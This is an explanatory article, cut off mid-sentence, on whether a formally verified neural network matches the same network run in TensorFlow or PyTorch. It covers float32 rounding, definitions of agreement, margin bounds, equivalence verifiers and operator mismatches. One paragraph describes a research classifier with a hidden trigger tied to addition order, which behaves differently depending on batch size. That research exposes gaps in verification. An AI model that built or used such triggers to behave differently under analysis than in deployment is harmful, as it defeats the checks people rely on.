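# Checking that a formally specified neural network matches the trained model in a deep-learning framework

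## What are the two things being compared, and what connects them?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers. Training sets those numbers from example data, and a software framework such as TensorFlow or PyTorch then computes the function on new inputs. Good results on test examples may not be enough when a wrong answer could injure someone, as in a self-driving car or a medical diagnosis. Researchers therefore try to prove properties of networks, for instance that no small change to an input image can change the network's answer.

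Proving something about a neural network requires a precise definition of it, so researchers write the network down a second time in a proof assistant or an automatic verifier. This definition is the formal model. The trained model is the original network, made up of its architecture and the numbers that training produced. Theorems are about the formal model, but the predictions people act on come from running the trained model in the deep-learning framework. If the two models differ, the deployed network can violate a theorem that is true of the formal model.

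### A network small enough to compute by hand

A feedforward network passes its input through a sequence of layers, without loops. In the simplest kind of layer, the dense layer, every output is a weighted sum of all the layer's inputs plus a constant called the bias. For inputs x_j, output number i is

b_i + Σ_j W_ij x_j

where W is the weight matrix and b holds the biases. The layer then applies an activation function to each sum. Common choices are ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with 0, and the sigmoid 1/(1 + e^(−v)), which squeezes any number v into the range between 0 and 1. Some layers use the identity and leave the sum alone, but a network built only from such layers collapses into a single weighted sum, so most networks need something non-linear somewhere. A classifier usually has one output per class and answers with the class whose output is largest. The gap between the largest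 and the second-largest output is its margin.

Brucker and Stell (2026), in *Formalizing Neural Networks*, document a formalisation of such networks in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL. One of their examples has two inputs, one output and just three numbers:

- weight on the first input: −4.7318925857543945
- weight on the second input: −4.610690593719482
- bias: 2.2737088203430176

An exported file in the documentation has "nor_model" in its name, which points to the training target. NOR is the logical function that gives 1 only when both inputs are 0. The weighted sums, rounded to seven decimals, fit that reading:

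| First input | Second input | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2.2737088 |
| 0 | 1 | 2.2737088 − 4.6106906 = −2.3369818 |
| 1 | 0 | 2.2737088 − 4.7318926 = −2.4581838 |
| 1 | 1 | 2.2737088 − 4.7318926 − 4.6106906 = −7.0688744 |

Only the first sum is positive. An activation function that gives 1 for positive numbers and 0 otherwise would turn the column into 1, 0, 0, 0, which is exactly NOR. A sigmoid would give about 0.907, 0.088, 0.079 and 0.001, and would still need a cut-off such as 0.5. Small errors wouldn't change the result in either case, because every sum is at least 2.27 away from zero.

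### What the framework stores and what it runs

TensorFlow.js, the JavaScript version of TensorFlow, saves a model's layer structure and training settings in a JSON text file, and its weights and biases in a binary file. For each group of weights or biases, the JSON file gives only a name, a shape and a number format. In the two-input example, the binary file is 12 bytes long, with four bytes for each of the three numbers.

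The instructions for doing the arithmetic are in the framework runtime, the software and hardware that compute predictions, and not in either file. The runtime treats the network as a graph of operators, which are primitive steps such as a matrix product or an activation function, with arrays of numbers passed between them. For each operator it calls a library routine, often one of several available. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt et al., 2025) cites a report that the choice of convolution algorithm on graphics processors can vary between four methods, from a plain loop to one based on Fourier transforms. A runtime may also fuse neighbouring layers into one step to save time. All these variants compute the same function on real numbers, but they can give slightly different answers in practice because of how computers store numbers.

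Most small models use float32, the 32-bit format of the IEEE 754 standard. It has one bit for the sign, eight for the exponent and 23 for the digits, and an implied leading 1 brings the precision to 24 binary digits. The spacing between neighbouring float32 numbers therefore grows with their size. Just above 1, the spacing is about 0.00000012. Just above 2^24 (16,777,216), it is 2, so float32 cannot represent 2^24 + 1. That number is halfway between two float32 numbers, and the standard's default rule rounds it to the one whose last binary digit is even, which is 2^24. Evaluating 2^24 + 1 − 2^24 from left to right in float32 therefore gives 0, while doing the subtraction first gives 1. Because float32 addition is not associative, a sum has a definite value only when the order of its terms is fixed.

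The two-input network already shows this on the input (1, 1). A dense layer usually computes the matrix product before adding the bias, so it first adds the two weights and gets about −9.34. The spacing between float32 numbers doubles at magnitude 8, so this intermediate sum loses its last binary digit. Adding the bias then gives −7.0688739. Adding the bias to the first weight, and then adding the second weight, loses nothing and gives −7.0688744, the exact sum of the three stored numbers. The discrepancy is 2^−21, about half a millionth, which cannot matter to a sum this far from zero. But larger networks add thousands of terms per layer, and the rounding error in their outputs needs a separate bound.

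### Why a network needs a formal model at all

Brucker and Stell point out that certification standards such as BS EN 50128, for railway software, and Common Criteria, for security, require a formal specification at their highest levels of assurance. Existing verification tools for meeting this requirement analyse human-readable source code, which a trained network does not have.

The runtime's code is the same for every network. The numbers determine whether a network computes NOR or recognises digits, and nobody chose each number for a purpose. A programmer asked for NOR would write something like "not (a or b)", which a reviewer could check at a glance. The trained version consists of the numbers −4.73, −4.61 and 2.27. A reviewer can recover the rule from these with four sums, because there are only four possible inputs. Another example in the same documentation, "compass", has nine inputs,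 a layer of three neurons and a layer of four, which makes 46 numbers, and a reviewer would learn very little from reading them.

The saved file can be seen as a program, though an unreadable one. Cordeiro and colleagues describe the common view of networks as programs that emerge from data. But verification also needs a formal semantics, an exact account of what each instruction means. In *Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks for Classification in Isabelle/HOL*, Brucker and Stell (2023) identify this as what is missing. The usual file formats do not supply it. Most verifiers read ONNX, an exchange format for networks, and Cordeiro and colleagues found that its documentation for convolution gave no proper mathematical definition, only that the operator "consumes an input tensor and a filter, and computes the output". Other entries sent the reader to NumPy, PyTorch or TensorFlow for the details.

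A formal model defines the function that each operator stands for. A person has to specify separately what the network should do, by stating it as a theorem.

A proof assistant, such as Isabelle/HOL or Lean, is a program for writing formal definitions and statements and for proving those statements. A small core program checks every step of a proof, whether a user or an automatic search found it, so a mistake in the search cannot produce a false theorem. The core itself belongs to the trusted base, the parts of a verification chain that people rely on without having proved or checked them.

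Automatic verifiers such as Marabou and α,β-CROWN take a network and a property, typically of the form "for every input x that satisfies P, the output satisfies Q", and either find a counterexample or report that none exists. The oldest benchmark in the field, ACAS Xu, concerns a network that advises an aircraft on avoiding collisions. One of its properties is that the network will not advise "clear of conflict" when an intruding aircraft is directly ahead and closing in.

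Both kinds of tool mostly treat the network as a function on real numbers. The Isabelle importer, which turns a TensorFlow.js file into a formal model, gives the stored numbers the real type by default. This makes proofs much easier, because real addition is associative and the theorems of calculus apply. But the formal model and the runtime then use different arithmetic, even when every weight is imported unchanged.

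### The chain, link by link

The trained model is the common ancestor of the theorem and the prediction:

```
model in the framework
        |
    saved file
        |
        +--> importer --> formal model --> theorem
        |
        +--> runtime --> GPU routines --> prediction
```

Saving the model is a shared step only if the predictions come from the same file that the importer reads. For example, the header of the "compass" file shows that Keras 2.10.0, TensorFlow's interface for building networks, generated the model and that version 3.19.0 of the TensorFlow.js converter then converted it. If a tester records predictions from the Keras model, the converter is on only one branch, so a fault in it can show up as a disagreement. Predictions recorded from the converted file would inherit the same fault as the imported network, and the two branches would agree.

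The link from the saved file to the formal model depends on the importer, which has to decode the bytes, assign each number to the right connection and replace each operator's name with a definition. Isabelle will not detect errors in these steps, because a definition with two weights swapped is still a valid definition of another network, and every proof about that network will be correct. Brucker and Stell therefore also prove lemmas that compare the imported model's outputs with recorded TensorFlow outputs. The last link on this side, from formal model to theorem, is the strongest in the chain because the proof assistant's core checks it.

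The other branch has no such check. The runtime loads the file, may rearrange the graph, and executes the operators using routines that round after almost every step. These routines may split a sum among many processors, so the order of addition can depend on the hardware and sometimes vary between runs.

The inputs can differ as well. A camera image is usually resized and rescaled before it reaches the network, and a theorem about pixel values between 0 and 1 does not apply to a runtime that receives values between 0 and 255. *TORCHLEAN* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026), which describes a framework for defining, running and verifying networks inside Lean, lists preprocessing, array shapes, padding conventions and number formats among the places where ordinary machine-learning bugs arise. Such bugs complicate verification because the wrong network often still loads and runs, and a verifier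 can still certify it.

The formal model and the runtime can produce different results because of how the file is converted, how operators are interpreted, how the input is prepared or how the arithmetic is done. Careful engineering can eliminate the first three causes. But as long as the formal model uses real numbers and the runtime uses float32, some numerical difference remains even after a perfect import.

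### The implementation gap

Cordeiro and colleagues, who include developers of several neural network verifiers, call this problem the "implementation gap". They write f for the original network and f* for the copy that a verifier analyses, normally an ONNX file. They say most publications in the field assume that a property proved for f* also holds for f, although there is no translation from f* back to f. In the Isabelle case, f* is the imported definition. Cordeiro and colleagues use "embedding gap" for a different problem, the gap between the objects a user cares about, such as a distance or a switch position, and the vectors that represent them inside the network.

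The term is not yet standard. George and colleagues describe a "semantic gap" between the network that runs and the artefact someone analyses, and they trace it through much the same chain, from PyTorch through export and ONNX to the verifier.

There is good evidence that the gap matters in practice. Cordeiro and colleagues cite Jia and Rinard, who devised a search for inputs on which a floating-point network violates a guarantee that a verifier had issued for its real-valued version. A verifier working in real numbers can also report a counterexample that the actual implementation does not reproduce.

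TorchLean uses one graph for both execution and proof, which removes the export step and narrows the gap between them. The graph can carry real-number or float32 arithmetic. A gap remains because TorchLean programs running on a graphics processor still call GPU routines from outside Lean, which George and colleagues mark as an explicit boundary instead of counting as verified code.

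## What would count as agreement between them?

The same formal model and runtime can agree under one reasonable definition of agreement and disagree under another. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) write f(x; θ) for the network as a function on real numbers, where x is the input and θ is all the weights and biases. They write r(x; θ, E) for the deployed network, where E is the deployment environment: the number format, the rounding rule, the order of operations, the libraries and the hardware. The formal model is f, and the framework runtime computes r.

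E has to include details that look harmless, such as batch size. Szász and colleagues built a digit classifier with a hidden trigger that reacts to the order of additions. In PyTorch on a graphics processor, it labelled 0.11% of the test images correctly when it processed them one at a time and 98.11% in batches of ten. Even without such a trigger, the last digits of a network's outputs can depend on the batch size.

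The two functions also accept different inputs. f takes any vector of real numbers, while r takes only vectors that the number format can represent, so a comparison can cover only those.

### Five definitions

Let D be a set of inputs that the runtime accepts, for example all images close to a given photograph, and let T be a finite list of test inputs from D. Suppose for now that r gives one definite answer per input. Leaving out θ and E, the candidates are:

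- Identical bits: f(x) and r(x) are the same floating-point numbers, bit for bit, for every x in D.
- Within ε on a domain: |f_i(x) − r_i(x)| ≤ ε for every output i and every x in D.
- Within ε on a list: the same inequality, but only for the inputs in T.
- Same class: f(x) and r(x) have their largest output in the same position, for every x in D.
- Same truth value: a chosen property P holds for f exactly when it holds for r.

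Brucker and Stell have Isabelle predicates for approximate comparison and for the position of the largest output.

The list runs roughly from strict to lenient. Identical bits imply all the other relations, as long as P concerns only inputs in D. Being within ε on D implies being within ε on T, but the converse fails however small ε is. Suppose f(x) = 0 for every x, while r computes

100·ReLU(x − 0.25) − 200·ReLU(x − 0.5) + 100·ReLU(x − 0.75)

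At x = 0 all three terms are 0, and at x = 1 they sum to 75 − 100 + 25 = 0. The agreement is perfect on the list T = {0, 1}, but the runtime outputs 25 at x = 0.5.

Two networks can give close outputs but different classes, or the same class with outputs that are far apart. The outputs (0.501, 0.499) and (0.499, 0.501) differ by only 0.002 in each position but give different classes, while (2, 1) and (200, 100) give the same class but differ by up to 198. *Revisiting Differential Verification* (Teuber, Kern and colleagues, 2024) reports pairs of real classifiers whose outputs stay within ε of each other throughout a region but give different classes somewhere in it.

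A property P is a yes-or-no statement about a whole network, such as "no input in D gets class 3". If f and r choose the same class everywhere in D, they must agree on every property that depends only on those classes. They can still differ on a property of the output values. For example, the outputs (2, 1) and (200, 100) give the same class, but only the first is consistent with "no output exceeds 150". Agreement on a single property is weak evidence of any other agreement. If f always chooses class 1 and r always chooses class 2, both satisfy "no input in D gets class 3" although they never choose the same class.

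Even when f and r are close, a property of f is guaranteed to hold for r only if f satisfies it with enough margin. If f and r differ by at most ε on D, and f(x) ≥ c + ε throughout D, then r(x) ≥ c throughout D. Without that margin, the property can hold for either one and fail for the other. Szász and colleagues point out that a slightly negative output of f can become 0 in r, so the runtime satisfies "output ≥ 0" where the formal model violates it.

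VNN-COMP, the annual competition for neural network verifiers, changed its rules this year because of such borderline cases. A verifier that reports a violated property has to supply a counterexample input, and the organisers run the network on it. Earlier editions accepted counterexamples that broke the stated limits by a small tolerance. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, explain that this tolerance changed the problem. A property could hold as written but fail in its loosened form, so one tool's proof and another tool's counterexample could both count as correct.

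The input must now meet its constraints exactly, and the organisers compute the outputs with a fixed version of ONNX Runtime, a program that executes ONNX files. If the outputs meet their constraints only to within 10^−4, the tool keeps its points, but the organisers do not penalise a rival tool that proved the property. The reference run has finite precision, so very close to a limit the verdict still depends on the implementation, although fixing the software version makes it repeatable.

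### The margin rule

The two networks are guaranteed to predict the same class if their corresponding outputs differ by at most ε and the margin between the largest and second-largest outputs exceeds 2ε.

To prove this, write u for the formal model's outputs and v for the runtime's outputs on one input. Let k be the class with the largest u, and let j be any other class. The margin condition gives u_k > u_j + 2ε. Then

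v_k ≥ u_k − ε > u_j + 2ε − ε = u_j + ε ≥ v_j

so class k also has the largest output in the runtime. The argument works equally well with u and v exchanged, so a tester can read the margin off recorded runtime outputs without evaluating the formal model.

Take formal outputs of 3.20, 3.05 and −1.00, which have a margin of 0.15:

| ε | 2ε | Worst case for the top two outputs | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
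| 0.01 | 0.02 | 3.19 and 3.06 | unchanged |
| 0.075 | 0.15 | 3.125 and 3.125 | tie |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 3.10 and 3.15 | can change |

The margin has to exceed 2ε because a margin of exactly 2ε allows a tie, as in the middle row. A margin that is too small does not prove a disagreement, since the runtime might equally return 3.21 and 3.04.

A network that compares a single output with a cut-off needs a smaller margin, because only one number can change. The output only has to be more than ε away from the cut-off, so the NOR network keeps all four answers for any ε up to 2.27.

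Many classifiers end with softmax, which turns outputs z_i into probabilities by dividing each e^(z_i) by the sum of all of them. Teuber, Kern and colleagues prove that a probability of at least δ for class i implies

z_i − z_j ≥ ln(δ/(1 − δ)) for every other class j

If the top class has probability at least δ, the other classes share at most 1 − δ. The ratio of two softmax probabilities is e^(z_i − z_j), so a top probability of 0.9 means that the top class's output before softmax exceeds every other by a margin of at least ln 9, about 2.197. Changing each of these outputs by at most ε then can't change the predicted class if ε is below 1.098. For ε = 0.001, a top probability of 0.501 is enough. If the top probability is below one half, as can happen with many classes, the tester has to check the margin directly.

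The rule can show that both models give the same class on a test list or on a region well inside one class, but not on a domain that contains a decision boundary. The margin of f shrinks to zero wherever f switches classes, so for any positive ε, some inputs near the boundary will fail the condition.

### Why exact equality is the wrong target

The formal model's output is usually a number that float32 cannot represent. For example, if a connection's weight and input are both 1 + 2^−23, which is a float32 number, their product is 1 + 2^−22 + 2^−46, which needs 47 binary digits where float32 has 24. The sigmoid of a non-zero float32 number is never a float32 number, because e^v is irrational for every non-zero rational v and every float32 number is rational. A NOR network with a sigmoid would fail a test for exact equality on all four inputs, even with perfect software.

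A tester could instead require r(x) to equal f(x) rounded to the nearest float32 number. Correct runtimes can fail this test too, so a failure would not show that a weight is wrong. For the NOR network on the input (1, 1), the exact sum is a float32 number, but the usual order of operations gives a different one.

Exact equality makes sense when both sides use the same finite arithmetic. Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer (2026), in *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings*, distinguish a network with exact rational arithmetic from the same network evaluated in a given finite-width arithmetic, which they specify by its number sizes, rounding rule and overflow rule. To match a float32 runtime bit for bit, a formal model would also have to fix the order of additions, which is part of E.

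### When the runtime has more than one answer

If the order of additions varies between runs, the same input can produce different outputs. For this case, Szász and colleagues define r(x; θ, E) as the set of all outputs with probability above zero. They leave out the probabilities, so the set includes an output that appears once in a million runs as well as the usual one.

If a neuron computes the earlier sum 2^24 + 1 − 2^24 in float32 and the order of addition can vary, r is the set {0, 1}, while f is 1.

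Agreement within ε should then mean that every member z of r(x; θ, E) satisfies |f_i(x) − z_i| ≤ ε for every output i. In the example, ε has to be at least 1. Requiring only that some member is close would be too lenient, because {0, 1} contains the exact answer and would pass with ε = 0. Likewise, "same class" has to mean that every member has its largest output in the same position as f. The margin rule still works, since its proof applies to each member separately.

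A single run produces only one member of the set of possible outputs, so a successful comparison may be little evidence about the next run. Repeated runs can show that ε is too small. If two runs on the same input differ by d in some output, one of them is at least d/2 away from f, whatever f is, so ε must be at least d/2. Repeated runs that all match do not give an upper bound on the ε needed, since a rarer order of additions may not have occurred yet.

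### Proving agreement over a whole domain

Several tools can prove that two networks agree on every input in a region. Researchers developed them mainly for compression, where a developer removes neurons from a trained network or reduces the precision of its numbers and wants a guarantee that it still behaves like the original. Researchers call two networks "ε-equivalent" if their outputs are within ε of each other throughout the region, and "top-1 equivalent" if they assign the same class to every input in it.

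*Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks* (Teuber, Kleine Büning and colleagues, 2021) proves that deciding ε-equivalence of ReLU networks is coNP-complete. The 2024 paper by Teuber, Kern and colleagues proves the same for top-1 equivalence. Anyone can check a proposed counterexample quickly by evaluating both networks on it, but unless P = NP, no algorithm can settle every case in time polynomial in the size of the networks.

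The largest difference between the two networks is hard to find because of their ReLU neurons, each of which either passes its input on or outputs 0. Once every neuron's state is fixed, both networks are linear, and a linear program can find the largest difference. But n neurons have up to 2^n combinations of states, or about 2 × 10^25 for 84 neurons.

The simplest approach joins the two networks into one that computes their difference and gives it to a general verifier. MILPEquiv encodes both networks as a mixed-integer linear program, with a variable for each ReLU's state. It can compare networks of different shapes, but the 2021 paper on geometric path enumeration reports success only on small ones, such as two digit classifiers with 84 ReLU neurons in total. Geometric path enumeration passes a whole set of inputs through both networks and splits the set wherever a ReLU changes state.

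Differential verification uses the similarity of the two networks. Let x₁ and x₂ be the values entering the same layer in each network. After the weighted sums, the difference is

W₁(x₁ − x₂) + (W₁ − W₂)x₂ + (b₁ − b₂)

If two networks have nearly equal weights and their values differ only slightly at one layer, the difference stays small at the next. Analyzing each network separately loses this information. If each network's output is known only to lie between 0 and 1, the difference could be anything from −1 to 1, even for two copies of one network. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) works through an example with two such copies, where tracking the difference gives exactly 0.

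Teuber, Kern and colleagues built the tool VeryDiff on this idea and tested it on networks from the ACAS Xu aircraft benchmark, which have five inputs and layers of 50 neurons. With up to 30% of the neurons removed, ε = 0.05 and two minutes per query, VeryDiff proved 150 of 306 queries and found counterexamples for 153. The general verifier α,β-CROWN proved 121 and found counterexamples for 150. On a digit classifier with 784 inputs and two layers of 100 neurons, VeryDiff settled 414 of 701 queries, even with a generous ε of 1. The largest networks in the experiments, with three layers of 1,024 neurons, were still far smaller than most deployed networks, and the regions were small neighbourhoods of single images or changes to a few pixels.

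Tracking the difference did not help with top-1 equivalence. The margin rule suggests this is because even a tiny difference can change the class near a decision boundary. Teuber, Kern and colleagues therefore propose a weaker relation with a built-in margin, which requires the same class only where the original network gives some class a probability of at least δ. On networks that classify particle jets for CERN, VeryDiff proved 77 queries of this kind and α,β-CROWN proved 18.

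*SimCert* (Li, Song and Li, 2026) relaxes ε-equivalence in another way, by requiring the two networks' outputs to be within ε of each other on at least a proportion γ of the domain. A worst-case test doesn't distinguish a compressed network that deviates on 0.5% of inputs from one that deviates on 10%. But *SimCert* measures the proportion by volume, and most of the volume of an image space consists of images no camera would produce. A high γ is therefore reassuring only if the domain resembles the inputs the network will receive.

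*Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses similar methods for a different question. It compares two runs of one network on neighbouring inputs to show that small input changes have small effects.

### Why these proofs stop short of the runtime

VeryDiff and its predecessors define both networks as functions on real numbers, so in the notation of Szász and colleagues they compare one f with another f. Given the original saved file and a correctly imported formal model, such a tool will find no difference. It would also find no difference for the neuron that adds 2^24, 1 and −2^24, because both real-valued versions give 1, even though a float32 runtime can return 0.

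Some verifiers round their computed bounds outwards to allow for their own rounding errors, so the bounds still contain the exact real-valued result. Teuber, Kern and colleagues note that this ignores the rounding that occurs when the network itself runs. They also found that none of the available equivalence tools had a principled argument for soundness in floating-point arithmetic.

*VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) describes a new version of the standard language for verification queries, in which one query can declare several networks and give each a number type such as float32. To query two networks together in the old version, users had to merge them into one ONNX file, so the file they verified was not one they deployed. The new version makes the intended arithmetic explicit, but the meaning of each operator still has to come from ONNX, which has no formal semantics.

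A check can instead start from the framework's own programs. *Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models* (Zhan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) compares the computation graphs of the same language model in two frameworks, HuggingFace Transformers and vLLM. Its tool, Emerge, looks for intermediate values that match to within 10^−2, then tries to justify each match with a general rule. It detected 10 of 13 known bugs and 8 new issues that developers later confirmed. But for GPU routines whose code it cannot analyse, Emerge checks the rule with random tests, so its result does not bound the difference for every input.

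A bound that reaches the runtime needs two parts. Let g be the real-valued function that the saved file defines. For every output and every input,

|f − r| ≤ |f − g| + |g − r|

An equivalence tool can bound the first term, provided it reads the file independently of the importer. Bounding the second term, the rounding error, requires analyzing the deployment environment. If the two bounds are 0.001 and 0.0001, the margin must exceed 0.0022 to guarantee that the runtime predicts the class stated in the theorem.

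## Which parts of the network's definition must match?

Two networks with identical weights and biases can still compute different functions, because the function also depends on the order of the layers, the formula behind each operator's name and the form of the input. In the "compass" file, for example, each dense layer has an "activation" entry with the value "linear", and the Isabelle importer has to supply the formula.

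That importer supports only dense layers and input and output markers, so several of the mismatches below cannot arise there. They matter for verifiers that read ONNX files, which can also contain convolution and normalisation layers.

### Layers, shapes and default values

Swapping two steps in a network can change its output without raising an error, because the shapes often still fit. For example, suppose one step adds 2 to its input and the next applies ReLU. An input of −1 gives ReLU(−1 + 2) = 1, but in the opposite order it gives ReLU(−1) + 2 = 2.

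Frameworks reject most mismatched shapes, but they stretch some arrays to fit, which programmers call broadcasting. Subtracting a column of three numbers from a row of three gives a table of nine differences, when the programmer may have wanted three. A lemma by Brucker and Stell shows that in Isabelle, the element-by-element product of two lists stops at the end of the shorter one. With three inputs and two weights, the third input therefore has no effect unless the network's definition checks the lengths. TorchLean prevents such errors by making the shape part of an array's type.

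Parameters left unset take default values, which can differ between frameworks. For example, leaky ReLU multiplies negative inputs by a small slope instead of replacing them with 0. The default slope is 0.3 in Keras's LeakyReLU layer but 0.01 in PyTorch and ONNX, so an input of −1 becomes −0.3 or −0.01. An importer that fills in a missing slope with the wrong framework's default can therefore produce a network whose outputs differ from the trained model's.

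### Training mode and inference mode

Some layers, such as dropout, behave differently in training than in inference (when the finished network makes predictions). In training, dropout sets each value to 0 with probability p and multiplies the remaining values by 1/(1 − p), which keeps the average unchanged. In inference, it does nothing. If dropout with p = 0.5 stayed on at the inputs of the NOR network, the output for (0, 1) would be wrong half the time. Whenever dropout removed the 1, only the bias of 2.27 would remain, and the network would output 1 instead of 0.

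Batch normalisation rescales each value x to

γ (x − μ)/√(σ² + ε) + β

where μ is a mean, σ² is a variance, γ and β come from training, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero (unrelated to the tolerance). During training, μ and σ² come from the current batch of inputs. During inference, the layer uses averages that it stored in training. If a dense network stays in training mode and receives one input at a time, every value is its own mean, so x − μ is 0 and the layer outputs β whatever the input. A formal model that uses the stored averages will disagree with that runtime on almost every input.

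ONNX's batch-normalisation operator has a training_mode attribute. According to Qualcomm's *Supported ONNX Ops*, its converter supports only the default value 0, which means inference. This restriction is a simple way to avoid a mismatch, because the formal model then needs only one definition of the operator.

The constant ε has to match too. Keras uses 0.001 by default, while PyTorch and ONNX use 0.00001. If σ² is 1 and x is one unit from the mean, the two constants give normalised values that differ by only about 0.0005. But if σ² is 0.001 and x − μ is 0.1, the normalised value is 2.24 with the Keras default and 3.15 with the PyTorch and ONNX default.

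### Padding, axis order and input preparation

A convolution slides a small array of weights, the filter, along the input and computes a weighted sum at each position. Zeros added around the input, called padding, let the filter cover the edges. When the number of zeros is odd, one end gets the extra zero. ONNX's *Conv* offers two settings for this: SAME_UPPER puts the extra zero at the end and SAME_LOWER puts it at the beginning. The choice can change the predicted class. Take the input 1, 1, 1, 1 and a filter of three 1s that moves two places at a time:

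| Setting | Padded input | Outputs |
|---|---|---|
| SAME_UPPER | 1, 1, 1, 1, 0 | 3, 2 |
| SAME_LOWER | 0, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 2, 3 |

The same thing can happen when someone rebuilds a TensorFlow network in PyTorch. TensorFlow's "same" padding puts the extra zero at the end and gives 3, 2, while a common PyTorch setting puts one zero at each end and gives 2, 3.

Axis order can change the output when a network flattens an image into a list for a dense layer. ONNX orders image data by image, channel, row and column, whereas TensorFlow by default puts the channel last. For an image of two pixels with a red and a green value each, the ONNX order gives r₁, r₂, g₁, g₂, so the weights 1, 1, −1, −1 compute total red minus total green. TensorFlow's order gives r₁, g₁, r₂, g₂, so the same weights compute the first pixel's total minus the second's. If both red values are 1 and both green values are 0, the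 result is 2 with the ONNX order and 0 with TensorFlow's.

Input preparation can change what a network computes without touching the network at all. The NOR network expects 0 for false and 1 for true. Some programs use −1 for false instead, and the weighted sums then become:

| First input | Second input | Weighted sum | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 (false) | −1 (false) | 11.62 | 1 |
| −1 (false) | 1 (true) | 2.39 | 1 |
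| 1 (true) | −1 (false) | 2.15 | 1 |
| 1 (true) | 1 (true) | −7.07 | 0 |

This is NAND, which gives 0 only when both inputs are true. The formal model should therefore include the preparation step, or the theorem should state the expected encoding as an assumption.

### One name, two hard sigmoids

The hard sigmoid replaces the sigmoid's curve with three straight pieces, which are faster to compute. Brucker and Stell define it in Isabelle as 0 below −2.5, 1 above 2.5, and 0.2v + 0.5 in between. Their table of activation functions maps it to the function of the same name in TensorFlow 2.8.0.

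Keras has since changed the formula. TensorFlow's page for *tf.keras.activations.hard_sigmoid*, last updated in June 2024, defines the function as 0 for v ≤ −3, 1 for v ≥ 3, and v/6 + 0.5 in between. Posit, which publishes the R interface to Keras 3, documents the same formula. The TensorFlow page for version 2.9 still had the formula that Isabelle uses.

If the NOR network ended in a hard sigmoid, the two definitions would give:

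| Input | Weighted sum | Isabelle | Keras 3 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 2.274 | 0.955 | 0.879 | 0.076 |
| (0, 1) | −2.337 | 0.033 | 0.111 | 0.078 |
| (1, 0) | −2.458 | 0.008 | 0.090 | 0.082 |
| (1, 1) | −7.069 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With a cut-off of 0.5, both functions give the same class on all four inputs. Both cross 0.5 at v = 0, so the classes agree for any weighted sum, and a test that compares only classes would never detect the mismatch in this network. A test that compares the outputs with a tolerance of 0.001 fails on three of the four inputs. It passes on (1, 1) because both functions are flat there.

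The class changes if the cut-off is 0.9, because 0.955 is above it and 0.879 is below. The difference is at most 1/12 (about 0.083), at v = ±2.5, but in a hidden layer later weights can enlarge it.

Rounding is unlikely to hide an error of this size in a small network. In *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation* (2025), Valot, Fabre and colleagues converted two Keras networks for helicopters to ONNX and then to C code for an embedded processor. In float32, the converted networks' outputs on the test data differed from the originals' by at most 7 × 10^−7. The hard-sigmoid difference is about 100,000 times as large.

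The saved file identifies the function only by name, which doesn't determine the formula. But the "compass" file also records that Keras 2.10.0 produced it, so an importer could use the version to choose a definition. The formal model would still be wrong for a runtime that loads the same network into Keras 3 and applies the new formula.

The documentation isn't reliable either. The page for TensorFlow's *tf.keras.ops.hard_sigmoid* in the same reference still gives the old formula, with an example in which an input of 1 gives 0.7. The new formula gives 0.667, so evaluating the function at 1 shows which formula an installed version uses.

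### Replacing the exponential with a polynomial

Brucker and Stell also define versions of softmax, the sigmoid and several other functions in which a Taylor polynomial replaces e^x:

1 + x + x²/2! + … + x^n/n!

This uses only basic arithmetic, so Isabelle can evaluate it exactly on rational numbers, which it cannot do for e^x. TensorFlow has no counterpart to these functions, so a formal model that contains one only approximates the trained model, even if every weight is right.

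The approximation can be very poor. At degree 2 the polynomial is p(x) = 1 + x + x²/2, which falls until x = −1 and then rises:

| x | e^x | p(x) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| −1 | 0.368 | 0.5 |
| −2 | 0.135 | 1 |
| −3 | 0.050 | 2.5 |

For the outputs (0, −3), softmax gives probabilities of 0.953 and 0.047. Replacing the exponential with its degree-2 Taylor polynomial gives 1/3.5 = 0.286 and 2.5/3.5 = 0.714, so the predicted class changes from the first to the second.

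For any two outputs a and b,

p(a) − p(b) = (a − b)(1 + (a + b)/2)

For two outputs a > b, the degree-2 softmax gives a the larger probability exactly when a + b > −2. It therefore picks the class with the largest output whenever the largest and smallest outputs add up to more than −2. This holds whenever every output is at least −1, unless they all equal −1.

True softmax depends only on the differences between outputs, so it gives (3, 0) and (0, −3) the same probabilities, but the polynomial version doesn't. On (3, 0), the polynomial version picks the right class but gives it a probability of 0.895 instead of 0.953.

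A higher degree isn't necessarily safer. The degree-3 polynomial always increases, but it is negative for x below about −1.6. For (0, −3), its values are 1 and −2. Dividing these by their sum, −1, gives "probabilities" of −1 and 2, so the wrong class again gets the larger value.

The NOR network also fails with a degree-2 sigmoid. Its output on (0, 0) is 0.433 instead of 0.907, below the cut-off of 0.5, so the network classifies all four inputs as 0. The degree-2 sigmoid is on the correct side of 0.5 for every negative sum but only for positive sums below 2, and the sum for (0, 0) is 2.27.

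The substitution is harmless when the polynomial is accurate over the range of values that reach it. The error is below 0.0002 at degree 2 for x between −0.1 and 0.1, and below 0.0003 at degree 12 for x between −3 and 0. If only the predicted class matters, the condition on the largest and smallest outputs is enough for a degree-2 softmax in the last layer. In each case, someone has to prove that the values stay in range for every input the theorem covers.

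### Generalised ReLU and GELU

Keras's ReLU takes three optional parameters: a maximum value, a threshold t and a slope α for inputs below the threshold. Brucker and Stell's generalised ReLU has the same three, but it treats low inputs differently. Leaving out the maximum, for an input v below t:

- Isabelle: αv
- Keras: α(v − t)

The Isabelle and Keras definitions agree if α or t is 0, which covers ordinary ReLU and leaky ReLU. If both are non-zero, the outputs differ by αt for every input below the threshold. With α = 0.1 and t = 1, an input of 0 gives 0 in Isabelle and −0.1 in Keras. Tests of a network with ordinary ReLU would not reveal this difference, so a user who sets both parameters to non-zero values needs a separate check.

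GELU is a smooth relative of ReLU that multiplies v by the probability that a standard normal variable is below v. The exact formula is

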